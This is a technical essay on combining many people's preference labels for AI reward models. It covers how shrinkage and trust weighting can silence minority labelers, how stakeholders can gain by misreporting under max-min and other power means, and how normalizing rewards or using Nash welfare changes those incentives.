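Pooling labels from many people can reduce the number needed to estimate each person's rewards. Zhong and colleagues assume that everyone's rewards depend on a few shared dimensions, which each party weights differently. With 1,000 features of an answer, 100 parties and three shared dimensions, their bound on the squared error is roughly a tenth of the bound for estimating each party separately, ignoring constants and logarithms. The parties must differ enough to reveal all the shared dimensions. If a small group cares about something that nobody else does, the method may miss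 it.

A developer can also account for uncertainty when deciding who is worst off. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (2022) gives an example in which a tiny drop in one group's utility, from just above 0.1 to just below it, changes which solution qualifies. The paper's remedy is to require a margin. If every recorded utility is within δ of the truth, the difference between two of them can be off by up to 2δ, so a solution found with a margin of 2δ still meets a looser standard on the true utilities. Stricter versions of the guarantee are not always achievable.

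Shrinkage, a standard statistical technique, moves each estimate towards the average, and moves uncertain estimates further. If true rewards have a standard deviation of τ across people, the adjusted reward is

average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (recorded reward − average).

In the example with a hundred people who are equally well off, τ is zero, so shrinkage sets everyone's estimate to the average and no one is wrongly singled out as worst off. When a person's recorded reward is below average and poorly measured, shrinkage raises their estimate toward the average, while the uncertainty penalty lowers it.

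### Silencing people with little data

Shrinkage harms a group that really is badly off, because it makes the group look more typical. Suppose a small group's true reward is 0.3, its estimate is exactly right, and the average is 0.5. If τ is 0.05 and the group's error is 0.1, shrinkage raises the estimate to 0.46. At p = −5, a gain for this group should count 21 times as much as a gain for someone at the average, but after shrinkage it counts only 1.6 times as much. Groups that supplied few labels lose priority this way, and they are often the same minorities that a low p was meant to protect.

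Methods that judge how reliable each person is carry a similar risk. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) adds a trust value for each person to the Bradley–Terry model. The model multiplies every reward gap by this value before it predicts that person's choice. The trust value of someone who chooses at random tends towards zero, so their labels stop mattering. If someone consistently contradicts the learned reward, their trust value becomes negative and the model reverses their labels. In synthetic tests where reliable people were the majority, the method learned the right direction about 99% of the time. It also trained simulated robots successfully when some of the feedback was adversarial.

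The method assumes that everyone is judging the same reward and that most people judge it correctly. This is reasonable when people are judging a robot with a defined task, but not when they want different things from a chatbot. Eve, who wants the opposite of what the other 99 people want, would get a negative trust value, and the model would count her objections as further evidence for the majority's view.

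Pooled data cannot separate this kind of disagreement from noise. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half of the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would if everybody chose at random. If each half is instead given its own rewards, with 1 for its first choice, 0.5 for its second and 0 for its third, both Nash welfare and max-min select B. Before discounting someone's labels, a developer can fit a reward model to that person's labels alone and test it on choices left out of the training data. Eve's model would predict her choices well, while a random labeler's would not. But a person with firm preferences could still fail the test if they had given too few labels to fit a separate model.

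## How misreporting pays, and in which direction

A stakeholder can create the same errors on purpose. Training uses only the recorded rewards, so we can also use the share formula to calculate how much a stakeholder gains by lying.

### The profitable lie reverses at p = 0

Suppose that Ann and Bob both truly have a conversion rate of 1, so honest reports give each of them half of the behaviour at any p below 1. Ann is honest, but Bob considers reporting a rate of 0.25 or 4. His true reward equals his share, which would be:

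| p | Bob reports 0.25 | Bob reports 1 (the truth) | Bob reports 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | any split is equally good | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| −5 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Max-min limit | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The exponent in the share formula, p/(1−p), changes sign at p = 0. Bob can therefore increase his share, and reduce Ann's by the same amount, by exaggerating his rate when p is above 0 or understating it when p is below 0. He gets a share of 0.80 by reporting a quarter of his true rate under max-min, or four times his true rate at p = 0.5.

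Bob's best lie is to look very hard, but not impossible, to satisfy. If he reported a rate of exactly zero, he would look like Dan, whom no policy can please, and there would be no reason for max-min training to give him anything.

### The race to understate

Ann can lie too. Under max-min, Bob's share is

k_Ann / (k_Ann + k_Bob),

where both rates are the reported ones. A lower k_Bob raises his share whatever Ann reports, and the same is true for her. If both may report anything from 0.25 to 1, both report 0.25. The split returns to 0.50 each, and the reports carry no information, because each of them would have reported 0.25 whatever their true rate was. At p = 0.5 the race runs the other way, and both report the highest rate allowed.

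When the true rates are equal, neither of them loses anything from this race. But suppose Bob's true rate is 0.5 and Ann's is 1. If both report honestly, Bob gets two thirds of the behaviour and each gets a reward of 0.33. If both report 0.25, they split the behaviour equally, so Bob's reward is 0.25 and Ann's is 0.50. The max-min objective then no longer protects Bob, who really is worse off.

People who stay honest also lose. Suppose 100 people with a true rate of 1 all want different things. If one of them reports 0.25, that person's share under max-min rises from 1% to 3.9%, while everyone else's falls only to 0.97%, a loss that few would notice. If 99 of them report 0.25, the one honest person's share falls to 0.25%. The first lie does much more damage when everyone else agrees. If Eve wants the opposite of what the other 99 want, max-min gives her 50% of the behaviour when she tells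 the truth and 80% when she reports 0.25.

### What the lie looks like in feedback

Developers don't ask people for a conversion rate, so people can only lie about it through their ratings or comparisons. With ratings, Bob understates his rate by giving every answer a quarter of the score he thinks it deserves. Exaggerating is harder if the scale has a maximum, because he can't report four times the score when he already thinks an answer written for him deserves full marks. A maximum therefore restricts lying more when p is above 0 than when it is below.

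With comparisons, Bob understates his rate by choosing less consistently. If the true gap between two answers is 2, under the Bradley–Terry model he would pick the better one 88% of the time. To make the gap look like 0.5, he needs to pick it only 62% of the time, and he can do this by tossing a coin on about two thirds of these comparisons. To exaggerate, he picks the better answer every time. Both patterns also occur among honest labelers.

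Understating through comparisons is risky, because random choices also hide what Bob wants. If he makes 20 such comparisons and picks the better answer with 62% probability each time, there is about a 9% chance that he picks the worse one more often. Training would then give him a larger share of answers he likes less. Low ratings don't carry this risk, because they can keep the answers in the right order.

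### Hiding satisfaction that will come anyway

Bob can also lie about how well off he is instead of how much he gains from each unit. Suppose that Ann and Bob each get 0.5 from the model's accuracy, which training will provide in any case, and that they disagree only about tone. Each also gets 1 per unit of behaviour in their preferred tone, so honest reports split the tone equally. Now Bob claims that accuracy is worth nothing to him. The objective raises his recorded reward until it matches Ann's:

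s_Bob = s_Ann + 0.5.

His share of the tone rises to 0.75. The result is the same at every p below 1, including p = 0, because the two recorded rewards always add up to 1.5 and any preference for equality makes them equal. The reversal at p = 0 therefore applies to lies about scale, while hiding a fixed amount of satisfaction benefits the person who does it whether p is above or below 0.

Voting researchers have studied this lie in a simpler setting, where people either approve of an option or don't. *Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024) considers groups that choose one project in each of several rounds. It proves that no deterministic rule that always maximizes the lowest utility is strategyproof, so under any such rule someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, even when everyone approves exactly one project per round.

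Their example has three people and two rounds. All three approve the same project in the first round, and each approves a different one in the second. Max-min has to pick the shared project first, and then only one person gets their favourite in the second round. One of the other two could instead claim to want a first-round project that nobody else approves. The only way to give everyone at least one success would then be to keep the shared project and pick the liar's favourite in the second round, so the liar would get a project they want in both rounds.

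Picking the project with the most approvals in each round maximizes the sum of utilities and is strategyproof in this setting. In the first table, stakeholders can gain by exaggerating at p = 1, but here an approval has no intensity to exaggerate, and a lie about one round can't affect another.

In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) call this lie free-riding. They prove that people can gain by it under every rule in two broad families of voting rules, except the utilitarian rule. Max-min belongs to one family. The other gives a person credit for each decision that goes their way, with less credit for later ones, and power means fit this description. At p = 0.5, for example, the credits for the first three decisions are 1, 0.41 and 0.32, the differences between successive square roots. At p = 0 and below, power means fit if the developer adds a positive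 constant so that nobody starts at zero. So people can gain by free-riding at every p below 1.

### Playing up what one is losing

*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) analyses a rule for dividing items such as family heirlooms, where people may share an item. The rule rescales each person's values so that getting everything would be worth 1, then applies leximin. Under this rule, people gain by reporting lower values for the items they are getting and higher values for the items they are not. The proof covers lies too small to change who receives part of which item.

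In one of their examples, three people divide four items. The first person values item a at 3, b and c at 1 each, and d at 0. The second values b at 3, d at 4, and a and c at 1 each. The third values c at 3, d at 4, and a and b at 1 each. If everyone is honest, the first person gets 55/59 of item a, about 93%, and the others share the rest of it. She gets all of a if she reports a value of 2.5 for it instead of 3, or if she tells the truth about a but reports 1.2 instead of 1 for both b and c.

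Both lies work because the rule measures her satisfaction as a fraction of the value she places on having everything. Getting all of item a truly gives her 3/5 on this measure, but under either lie it appears to give her only 5/9, which is what the others get without any of item a. Rescaling therefore doesn't prevent this kind of lie, a problem the next section takes up.

Under Nash welfare, the same lies are less useful. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that changing the reported value of an item a person isn't receiving has no effect unless the change is large enough to win them some of it. Lying about items they are receiving can still help, but whether they should overstate or understate the value depends on everyone's values. In one example, the best report for an item truly worth α is √α, which understates values above 1 and overstates values below 1.

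### Claiming a more extreme position

*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies groups that answer several yes-or-no questions together when only some combinations of answers are logically consistent. A person's dissatisfaction is the number of questions on which the group's answer differs from theirs. The paper considers two egalitarian properties: maximin, which requires minimizing the dissatisfaction of the worst-off person, and equity, which requires minimizing the difference in dissatisfaction between the most and least dissatisfied people. Neither property is compatible with strategyproofness.

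The proof uses six questions and allows only four combinations of answers: yes to none of them, to the first two, to the first three, or to all six. Suppose Ann wants none and Bob wants the first three. Both properties select the first two, which leaves Ann dissatisfied on two questions and Bob on one. If Bob instead claims to want all six, that outcome appears to leave him dissatisfied on four. Both properties now select the first three, which appears to leave Ann and Bob dissatisfied on three each. This is the outcome Bob actually wants.

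A user who slightly prefers short answers could do the same by pretending to hate anything longer than a sentence. The compromise then moves towards the user's real preference, while the user still appears dissatisfied.

Botan and colleagues also find that under any rule with the maximin property, people never do better by staying out of the process or by reporting the exact opposite of their views. Either move can benefit them under rules with the equity property. In this setting, then, max-min gives people a reason to exaggerate their dissent but not to withhold feedback altogether.

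### Lies that need almost no information

In most of these examples, the liar knows what everyone else reported. Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, ask whether people can gain without knowing this. They call a rule obviously manipulable if some lie gives a person a better worst case or a better best case than telling the truth, across all the reports others might make.

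A small example shows why max-min fails this test. Bob and Ann share two items that they can't split, and each person's values must add up to 1. Bob values the first item at 0.6 and the second at 0.4. If he reports this honestly and Ann reports 0.9 and 0.1, max-min gives her the first item and him the second, because the lowest value is then 0.4 rather than 0.1. If he instead reports 1 and 0, he gets the first item unless Ann reports the same and wins the tie, because giving him only the second would make the lowest value 0. Whoever the tie-breaking rule favours can therefore guarantee themselves their favourite item by lying, which they can't do by being honest.

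Psomas and Verma prove that every rule that maximizes the lowest utility is obviously manipulable, even with values normalized in this way and even if it breaks ties at random. Their proof for more than two people uses three people and four items. They prove the same result for rules that maximize Nash welfare. But with three or more people and a suitable tie-breaking rule, maximizing the sum of normalized values allows no obvious manipulation, although less obvious lies can still benefit the people who tell them.

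The form of the feedback can make misreporting less obviously profitable. In the multi-round setting, Elkind and colleagues find that max-min is obviously manipulable when people may approve of nothing in a round, but not when everyone has to approve at least one project in every round and ties always favour people in a fixed order. People can still free-ride by approving a project that has no chance of winning. Forced comparisons impose a similar requirement, since an annotator has to pick one of the two answers.

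### What a liar has to know

To benefit from lying about scale, Bob needs to know whether p is above or below 0. If he thinks that p = 0.5 and max-min are equally likely, each lie in the first table gives him 0.80 half the time and 0.20 the other half, which averages to 0.50, the same as telling the truth. A developer could discourage these lies by keeping p secret, but the public could not then check how the model weighs people's interests. Secrecy would not stop Bob from claiming that accuracy is worth nothing to him, because that lie benefits him at every p below 1.

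To hide his satisfaction safely, a stakeholder needs to know what the model will do anyway. If its accuracy were in doubt, his claim could help make it less accurate. Even if he is right about accuracy, the effect on everything else can be hard to predict. Lackner and colleagues show that working out whether free-riding will help is computationally hard for most of the rules they study, and can require knowing everyone's preferences on every issue. They don't regard this as a firm barrier, since modern software often solves such problems in practice.

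People can also lie without working out the result, so it matters how often lying backfires. Under leximin, free-riding never leaves the liar worse off, but it can when a rule settles issues one after another, because early changes affect later decisions. In one example with five voters and five issues, a voter who tells the truth gets her way on three issues. If she hides her approval of an option that is sure to win, she gains the next issue but loses the last two, so she gets her way on only two. In simulations, Lackner and colleagues found that the risk of such losses was significant, although gains were more likely. A developer who repeatedly retrains a model and sets people's weights by their past satisfaction is using a similar sequential procedure.

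### One person's labels and a group's

When training pools many people's labels, one person who lies has little influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves, for rewards that are linear in an answer's features, that a model trained on pooled labels gives people the same welfare as a lottery. For each prompt, the lottery draws a labeler at random and follows their choice. Someone who supplies 20 of 100,000 labels therefore has about 0.02% of the influence. They can still gain a little by exaggerating their preferences. For example, a person who would honestly pick an answer 62% of the time gains by picking it every time. If everybody already picks the answer they prefer every time, the lottery is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

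This guarantee assumes that the deployed model faces the same choices between two answers as the labelers did. Training often selects the best of many answers, and a lie about one pair can then affect the rest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the Borda scoring implicit in pooled training can give annotators a reason to misreport. In the earlier example with ten people, B won with an average of 70% against A's 60%. If three of the six people who rank A first claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 55% and A wins. If only two of them lie, A and B tie, and if only one does, B still wins.

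Separate rewards remove much of this dilution. Under max-min, a person's influence depends on their recorded reward, not on how many labels they supplied, so 20 misleading labels can matter as much as 2,000. Dilution returns if the stakeholder is a group whose members share one reward model. Suppose two groups of 100 people have the same true reward gaps, and everyone supplies the same number of labels. On a pair of answers with a gap of 2, one member who chooses at random shrinks their group's fitted gap by about 2%. If all the group's gaps shrank by that much, its share under max-min would rise only from 50% to 50.5%.

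A coordinated group can do far more. If 68 of its 100 members chose at random on such pairs, the fitted gap would shrink to a quarter of its true size. If all the group's gaps shrank by the same proportion, it would get 80% of the behaviour. Members who agree about what they want all benefit from this, so none has a reason to expose it. Sixty-eight careless or undecided people could produce the same labels, so coordination is hard to prove from the data alone.

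MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof either, and a later section covers median rules and payments designed to make honesty more attractive.

### Evidence from real feedback

The results so far are theorems and constructed examples, which show that annotators can gain by lying but not that they actually do it. The closest documented behaviour is in recommendation systems, where people try to influence what they see next.

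Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a custom music player. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the others only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical tastes. They also gave each participant one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Expecting personal recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure. Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the experimenters can't explain these patterns.

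In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants reported adjusting their behaviour on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked so that the platform would not show them too much of it. People can therefore hide satisfaction to change what an algorithm does without knowing the mathematics.

It is uncertain whether this behaviour carries over to labelling for AI training. A listener who hides their enjoyment of a song is usually trying to improve their own recommendations, not to take influence from someone else, and will soon hear the result. A contractor who labels answers for a model used by millions has little personal stake in its behaviour and may lose work for labelling inconsistently. The incentive to misreport is stronger for people who depend on the model, or for an organized group that knows its ratings will determine how much weight it gets. A developer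 who announces that the least satisfied group will get priority gives such a group both a motive to misreport and the most important information it needs to do so.

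## Putting rewards on a common scale before combining them

Bob gains by reporting a conversion rate of 0.25 or 4 instead of 1 only because the developer combines the reported rewards without rescaling them. The developer can first normalize the rewards, which means rescaling each stakeholder's rewards to a common standard. For example, if each stakeholder's best answer is set to 1 and their worst to 0, Bob's three possible reports become identical.

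### Five common scales

In the table, r is one stakeholder's reward for an answer, and the other quantities also refer to that stakeholder alone.

| Method | Rescaled reward | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Range | (r − worst) / (best − worst) | Getting their best answer instead of their worst matters equally to everyone |
| Fixed sum | (r − worst) / sum of (r − worst) over all answers | Everyone has the same total to gain across the answers |
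| Fixed maximum | r / best | Everyone's best answer is equally good, and zero means the same for all |
| Equal variance | (r − mean) / standard deviation | A typical difference between answers matters equally to everyone |
| Share of own best | average reward under the policy / highest average any allowed policy could give | Losing a given percentage of one's best outcome is equally bad for everyone |

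Range, fixed-sum and equal-variance normalization cancel any constant added to a person's rewards, which is useful because comparisons don't determine that constant. The other two methods need a meaningful zero. If someone's rewards run from 0.9 to 1, they stay in that range under a fixed maximum but spread out to fill 0 to 1 under range normalization. Equal variance gives below-average answers negative rewards, so it suits the plain sum, but a developer who wants a lower p would again have to add a constant.

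The methods also disagree about people who are easy to please. Suppose there are ten answers and each person gives a reward of 1 to the answers they like and 0 to the rest. After rescaling, the gap between a liked and a disliked answer is:

| Answers the person likes | Range or fixed maximum | Fixed sum | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 5 of 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.3 |

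Scaling each person's rewards to a fixed sum gives someone who likes only one answer nine times the weight of someone who objects to only one. Scaling them to equal variance gives these two people the same weight, and gives less to someone who likes half the answers.

### What rescaling removes

Aziz (2019) observes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that normalization removes the advantage that magnified utilities have under the sum and scaled-down utilities have under the minimum. In the example of 100 stakeholders who all want different things, the utility monster's conversion rate of 100 and Carol's rate of 0.01 both become 1. Every stakeholder then gets 1% of the behaviour at any p below 1. At p = 1 every split is equally good, so giving the monster everything is no longer better than the alternatives.

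Putting rewards on a common scale works whether the original scale came from lying, erratic labeling or how strongly someone really feels. It can therefore correct a careless labeler's shrunken reward gaps without the developer having to find out why they shrank.

### The argument for the 0–1 range

In economics, relative utilitarianism is the rule that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it in *Relative Utilitarianism* from weakened versions of the axioms in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

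*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a simpler derivation, based on a planner who ranks options and lotteries over them on behalf of a group. The planner must rank lotteries by expected utility, favour any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and ignore who holds which preferences. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem already implies that such a planner maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, but it does not determine the weights.

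Arrow's conditions would also stop the planner from considering what people think of unavailable options, or which other options are available. Peitler and Schlag object that this discards the evidence about how strongly people hold their preferences. They borrow an example in which four of five children prefer option x to option y. Under x, those four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth child dies of an illness. Under y, they get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. Option x wins on votes alone. To see how little the extra toy matters, the planner has to consider other possibilities, such as one in which one of the four dies instead.

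Their remedy lets the planner ignore an option only if each person would be exactly as happy with some lottery over the remaining options. An option that is better or worse than all the others for somebody fails this test, so everyone's best and worst options still count. Relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that meets the conditions. The range used for scaling covers either the available options or all possible ones, depending on which of Arrow's conditions the planner relaxes. Dhillon and Mertens's version needs all possible ones. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that Dhillon and Mertens assume a set of options broad enough to include everyone's best and worst.

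These results support adding the rescaled rewards, which is the p = 1 case. A planner who ranks lotteries by expected utility can't use Nash welfare or max-min. Combining range normalization with a low p therefore means giving up the expected-utility requirement, as Sprumont did in a 2013 paper that derives an egalitarian rule for rescaled utilities.

### The argument for equal variance

Range normalization ignores everything between a person's highest and lowest ratings. Suppose one stakeholder rates 50 of 100 answers at 1 and the other 50 at 0. Another rates one answer at 1, one at 0, and the rest at 0.45 or 0.55 in equal numbers. Their ranges are the same, but in most choices the first stakeholder's ratings differ by 1 and the second's by 0.1, so the first counts ten times as much. Scaling both sets of ratings to equal variance instead reduces that ratio to about 1.7.

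*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses cases like this to argue for equal variance. It is mainly about how to weigh moral theories when we are unsure which is right, and it proposes that equally credible theories should have "equal say". The paper considers the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, which doesn't apply when weighing people.

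To define "equal say" precisely, the paper treats a person's rewards for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. Someone indifferent between all the options has equal coordinates and no influence. A person's say is their distance from the nearest such point. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards, so equal say requires equal variance. If distance instead means the largest difference in any single coordinate, it is half the range, so equal say requires range normalization. The paper considers straight-line distance more natural but does not rely on this argument alone.

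Its other argument assumes complete uncertainty about what everyone else wants. Slightly increasing a participant's weight should then improve the expected result by that participant's standards, and the improvement should be the same size for every participant. If the same scale is used to measure the improvement and to make the choice, only scaling everyone's rewards to equal variance satisfies this condition.

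### Differences in stakes disappear

All five methods remove real differences in intensity along with false ones. When the other 99 stakeholders all want the same answer, range normalization cuts Carol's share under max-min from about 99% to 50%. But the others still lose 49.5 units of reward in total, while she gains only 0.005. After normalization, a nearly indifferent person counts as much as someone who cares a great deal, though at p = 1 the 99 would outvote her.

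Peitler and Schlag give a totally indifferent person like Dan a rescaled utility of zero for every option. This doesn't affect a sum, but a developer using max-min would have to leave him out. In practice, noise can hide his indifference. If his true reward is the same for 100 answers and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 0.25 on average. Range normalization would then stretch that difference to fill the whole scale, even though it is only noise.

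A developer can preserve some differences in stakes by rescaling each person's rewards across all prompts together instead of one prompt at a time. Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about two equally common prompts. Ann's reward gap is 10 on a medical question and 1 on a question of style, and Bob's gaps are the reverse. Rescaling each prompt separately turns all four gaps into 1, so both decisions are ties. If coin tosses settle them, each person gets half of their maximum on average. Rescaling across both prompts keeps the ratio of 10 to 1, so Ann gets her way on the medical question, Bob gets his on style, and each gets 91% of their maximum. But if all of Ann's gaps were ten times larger, the results would be the same under either method.

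Rescaling each prompt separately can also make choices circular. When a prompt has only two candidate answers, range normalization sets the gap between them to 1 for everyone, so combining the rewards amounts to a majority vote. If three people rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that any method of this kind can produce such cycles if it rescales within each decision.

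### The choice of options changes the result

Suppose a model must choose one of three options for Ann and Bob, whose rewards already run from 0 to 1:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Y wins under all three rules. Suppose the developer then adds an option W that Ann rates at 0 and Bob at −4. Nobody wants W, but it stretches Bob's range from 1 to 5. His rescaled rewards become 0.84 for X, 1 for Y and 0.8 for Z. X now beats Y under the sum (1.84 against 1.6) and under both the product and the minimum (0.84 against 0.6). Ann therefore gains if the developer includes options that Bob hates, and Bob has a reason to hide how much he hates them.

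Scaling everyone's rewards to equal variance has this weakness too, and the result also depends on how many times each kind of option appears. For example, a list with ten nearly identical bad answers has a different variance from a list with only one such answer.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, avoid best and worst options altogether. They study how to divide consumption between people with different attitudes to risk, and set the level and slope of everyone's utility function equal at the poverty line z:

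(u(x) − u(z)) / u′(z).

Suppose the poverty line z is 1, and one person's utility from consuming x is √x while another's is x. The first person consumes 0.9 and the second 1.1. If a policy's developer scales each person's utility to be 0 at zero consumption and 1 at the poverty line, a small gain in consumption adds utility at a rate of 0.53 per unit for the first person and 1 for the second, so the second gets priority despite being above the line. Under Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale, the first person's rate rises to 1.05, so the first person gets priority. They prove that their scale in general gives priority to people below the line over those above it when people are averse to risk.

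Their method needs a quantity that each person can have more or less of, such as consumption. A developer could try using a barely acceptable answer as the line, but stakeholders could then exploit it by understating the value of small improvements near that line, which makes the divisor smaller and all their other gains larger.

### Exaggerating within the scale

Normalization doesn't stop Ann from lying about the middle of her scale. If she reports 0.1 for Y instead of 0.6, Y's sum falls to 1.1 and its product and minimum both fall to 0.1. X then wins under all three rules, which raises Ann's true reward from 0.6 to 1 and lowers Bob's from 1 to 0.2. Range normalization doesn't change her report because her best and worst options are still at 1 and 0.

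She doesn't have to know Bob's scores precisely. Suppose she knows that he will give Y a 1 and Z a 0, and considers every score between 0 and 1 equally likely for X. If she reports y for option Y, X wins whenever Bob's score for it is above y, whether the developer uses the sum, the product or the minimum. Her expected reward is

(1 − y) × 1 + y × 0.6 = 1 − 0.4y,

which is highest at y = 0. If Y's main rival were Z, she would do best to give Y a 1. A middle score is the best choice in neither case.

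*range voting harmful* (2024) applies this argument to range voting, in which voters score each candidate on a fixed scale, here 0 to 1, and the highest total wins. In its model, voters want to support their preferred candidate as strongly as possible in whatever contest decides the election. Their expected regret is linear in each score, so the best score is always 0 or 1. The resulting scores can contradict the voter's ranking. Someone who prefers p to q, q to r and r to s, and expects the deciding contest to be either p against q or r against s, should give 1 to p and r and 0 to q and s. A reward model trained on these scores would wrongly learn that the voter prefers r to q.

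*Preference Intensity Representation* similarly finds that, in large elections, two scoring rules that allow the same extreme ballots lead to the same strategic outcomes, so allowing finer scores in between doesn't change those outcomes. The result fails in small electorates, which matters if a developer combines the rewards of only a few groups.

When everyone exaggerates, the scores can become useless. If Ann gives Y a 0 and Bob gives X a 0, X and Y tie under the sum. Under the product and the minimum, all three options score zero, including Z, which both of them like least. But misreporting can also remove the effect of preference intensity and still leave a reasonable division. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studies people who divide goods and may misreport their utilities. When each person responds optimally to the others, the possible outcomes include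 those of a market in which everyone starts with an equal income, subject to a technical constraint.

Honest people would be at a disadvantage against strategic ones, but not everyone is strategic. *range voting harmful* accepts that range voting can work on committees whose members want the result to reflect everyone's views. But even honest scores depend on the scale. During the 2012 French presidential election, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues asked voters to grade the candidates on scales such as 0 to 2, −1 to 1 and 0 to 20. Converting the grades to the same units would not have made the results match, partly because negative grades had a symbolic meaning that affected some candidates more than others. Stretching two people's scores to the same range may therefore not make the scores comparable if the people used different rating scales.

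### How far equal variance helps

Scaling everyone's scores to equal variance discourages some exaggeration, because pushing middle scores to the extremes often increases the variance, and the developer then shrinks all of that person's scores. Honesty is Ann's best strategy if there are many stakeholders and she thinks every pair of options is equally likely to be in a close contest. Her expected benefit is then proportional to the covariance between her reported scores and her true rewards. When the variance of her scores is fixed, this covariance is highest if she reports her true rewards, apart from an added constant and a change of unit. Under range normalization, with the same beliefs, she would give 1 to every option whose true reward is above her average and 0 to the rest.

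The condition fails in the example because Ann knows that the real contest is between X and Y. When scores are scaled to equal variance, Y still wins if everyone reports honestly, but X wins once Ann's score for Y drops below 0.2. The threshold is the same under range normalization, so her report of 0.1 still makes X win.

Equal variance does change her best lie. When she is honest, X leads Y by 0.97 standard deviations in her scores. Reporting 0 for Y increases the lead to 2.12. Reporting 1 for X, 0.5 for Z and 0 for Y increases it to 2.45, because a middle score for Z keeps the variance down. Equal variance can thus reward her for ranking her least favourite option above an acceptable compromise.

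### Each person's own best as the benchmark

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a solution to bargaining problems in 1975 that measures each person's result against the best they could hope for. It starts from a disagreement point, d, which is what each person gets if they reach no agreement. It then raises everyone's

(u − d) / (best − d)

equally until no further equal increase is possible. As Fleurbaey and Zuber note, the solution equalizes normalized utilities instead of maximizing their sum.

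If the model can alternate between options and d is zero for both people, the solution for Ann and Bob is to choose X a third of the time and Y the rest. Each then gets 73% of their best outcome. If Ann reports 0.1 for Y, the share of X rises to 53%, which gives her a true reward of 0.81 and Bob 0.58. Judged by her reported rewards, she gets only 58% of her best outcome, the same as Bob.

She could produce the same effect by leaving her score for Y at 0.6 and claiming that X is worth 6, since only the ratio matters. People can therefore manipulate the benchmark by overstating the value of their best outcome as well as by understating the value of everything else. Bob can respond by reporting 0 for X. If both misreport in these ways, the model splits its choices equally, and Ann gets 0.80 and Bob 0.60. Honest reporting hurts Ann more here because she is more willing to compromise, so the solution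 gives Bob more of what he wants.

Brodkey and colleagues also compare each group's reward with what the best single policy for that group would give it. They call this ratio distortion and bound it for every group. A distortion of 1.08 means the group's best policy would give it 8% more reward. Their method keeps a candidate policy for every group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the candidates for that user's groups. After each comparison, it shifts those candidates towards the chosen answer and adjusts their weights according to how well each did against the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

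With enough data, the method guarantees that no group's distortion exceeds

(λ/2) × (e^λ + 1) / (e^λ − 1),

where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ measures how consistently people choose the better answer. The limit is 1.08 at λ = 1, 2.07 at λ = 4 and 5.0 at λ = 10. It gets worse as choices become more consistent, because someone who always picks the better answer gives no evidence of how much better it is. No method can improve on this limit in general if the information about users reveals nothing about their preferences. But if the members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

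Distortion in the experiments was much lower than the limit. In ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with perfectly consistent choices, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 under the group method and 1.28 under a method that learns one policy for everyone. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so most of the group method's advantage came from avoiding the harm that the shared policy did to some groups. In synthetic ratings of six answers to a question about the sky, two of them factually wrong, random choice did much worse than the group method, with a distortion of 1.74 against 1.07.

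Comparing each group with its own best outcome still leaves comparisons between its members. Brodkey and colleagues average the members' rewards, so a member with larger gaps between rewards counts for more. The guarantee also assumes that people's choices reflect their true rewards. When groups don't overlap, each can have its own policy, so lying about one group's best outcome takes nothing from the others. But overlapping groups have to share, and a coordinated group could try to pull the mixture towards itself by always rejecting the answers that other groups favour. A single user might find it easier to change groups, since the method infers membership from information such as custom instructions, which users write themselves.

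## What Nash welfare's indifference to scale does and does not prevent

A developer who uses Nash welfare, the p = 0 case, doesn't need to put people's rewards on a common scale first. Multiplying Bob's rewards by a positive constant multiplies the product of everyone's rewards by the same constant for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

No other power mean has this property. Suppose one policy gives two people rewards of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. Every power mean scores these policies equally. If the first person doubles their reported rewards, the pairs become (2, 2) and (4, 1), and the sums of their p-th powers differ by

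(4^p + 1) − 2 × 2^p = (2^p − 1)².

This difference is zero only at p = 0, where both products are 4. At every other p, and under max-min, changing the unit breaks the tie.

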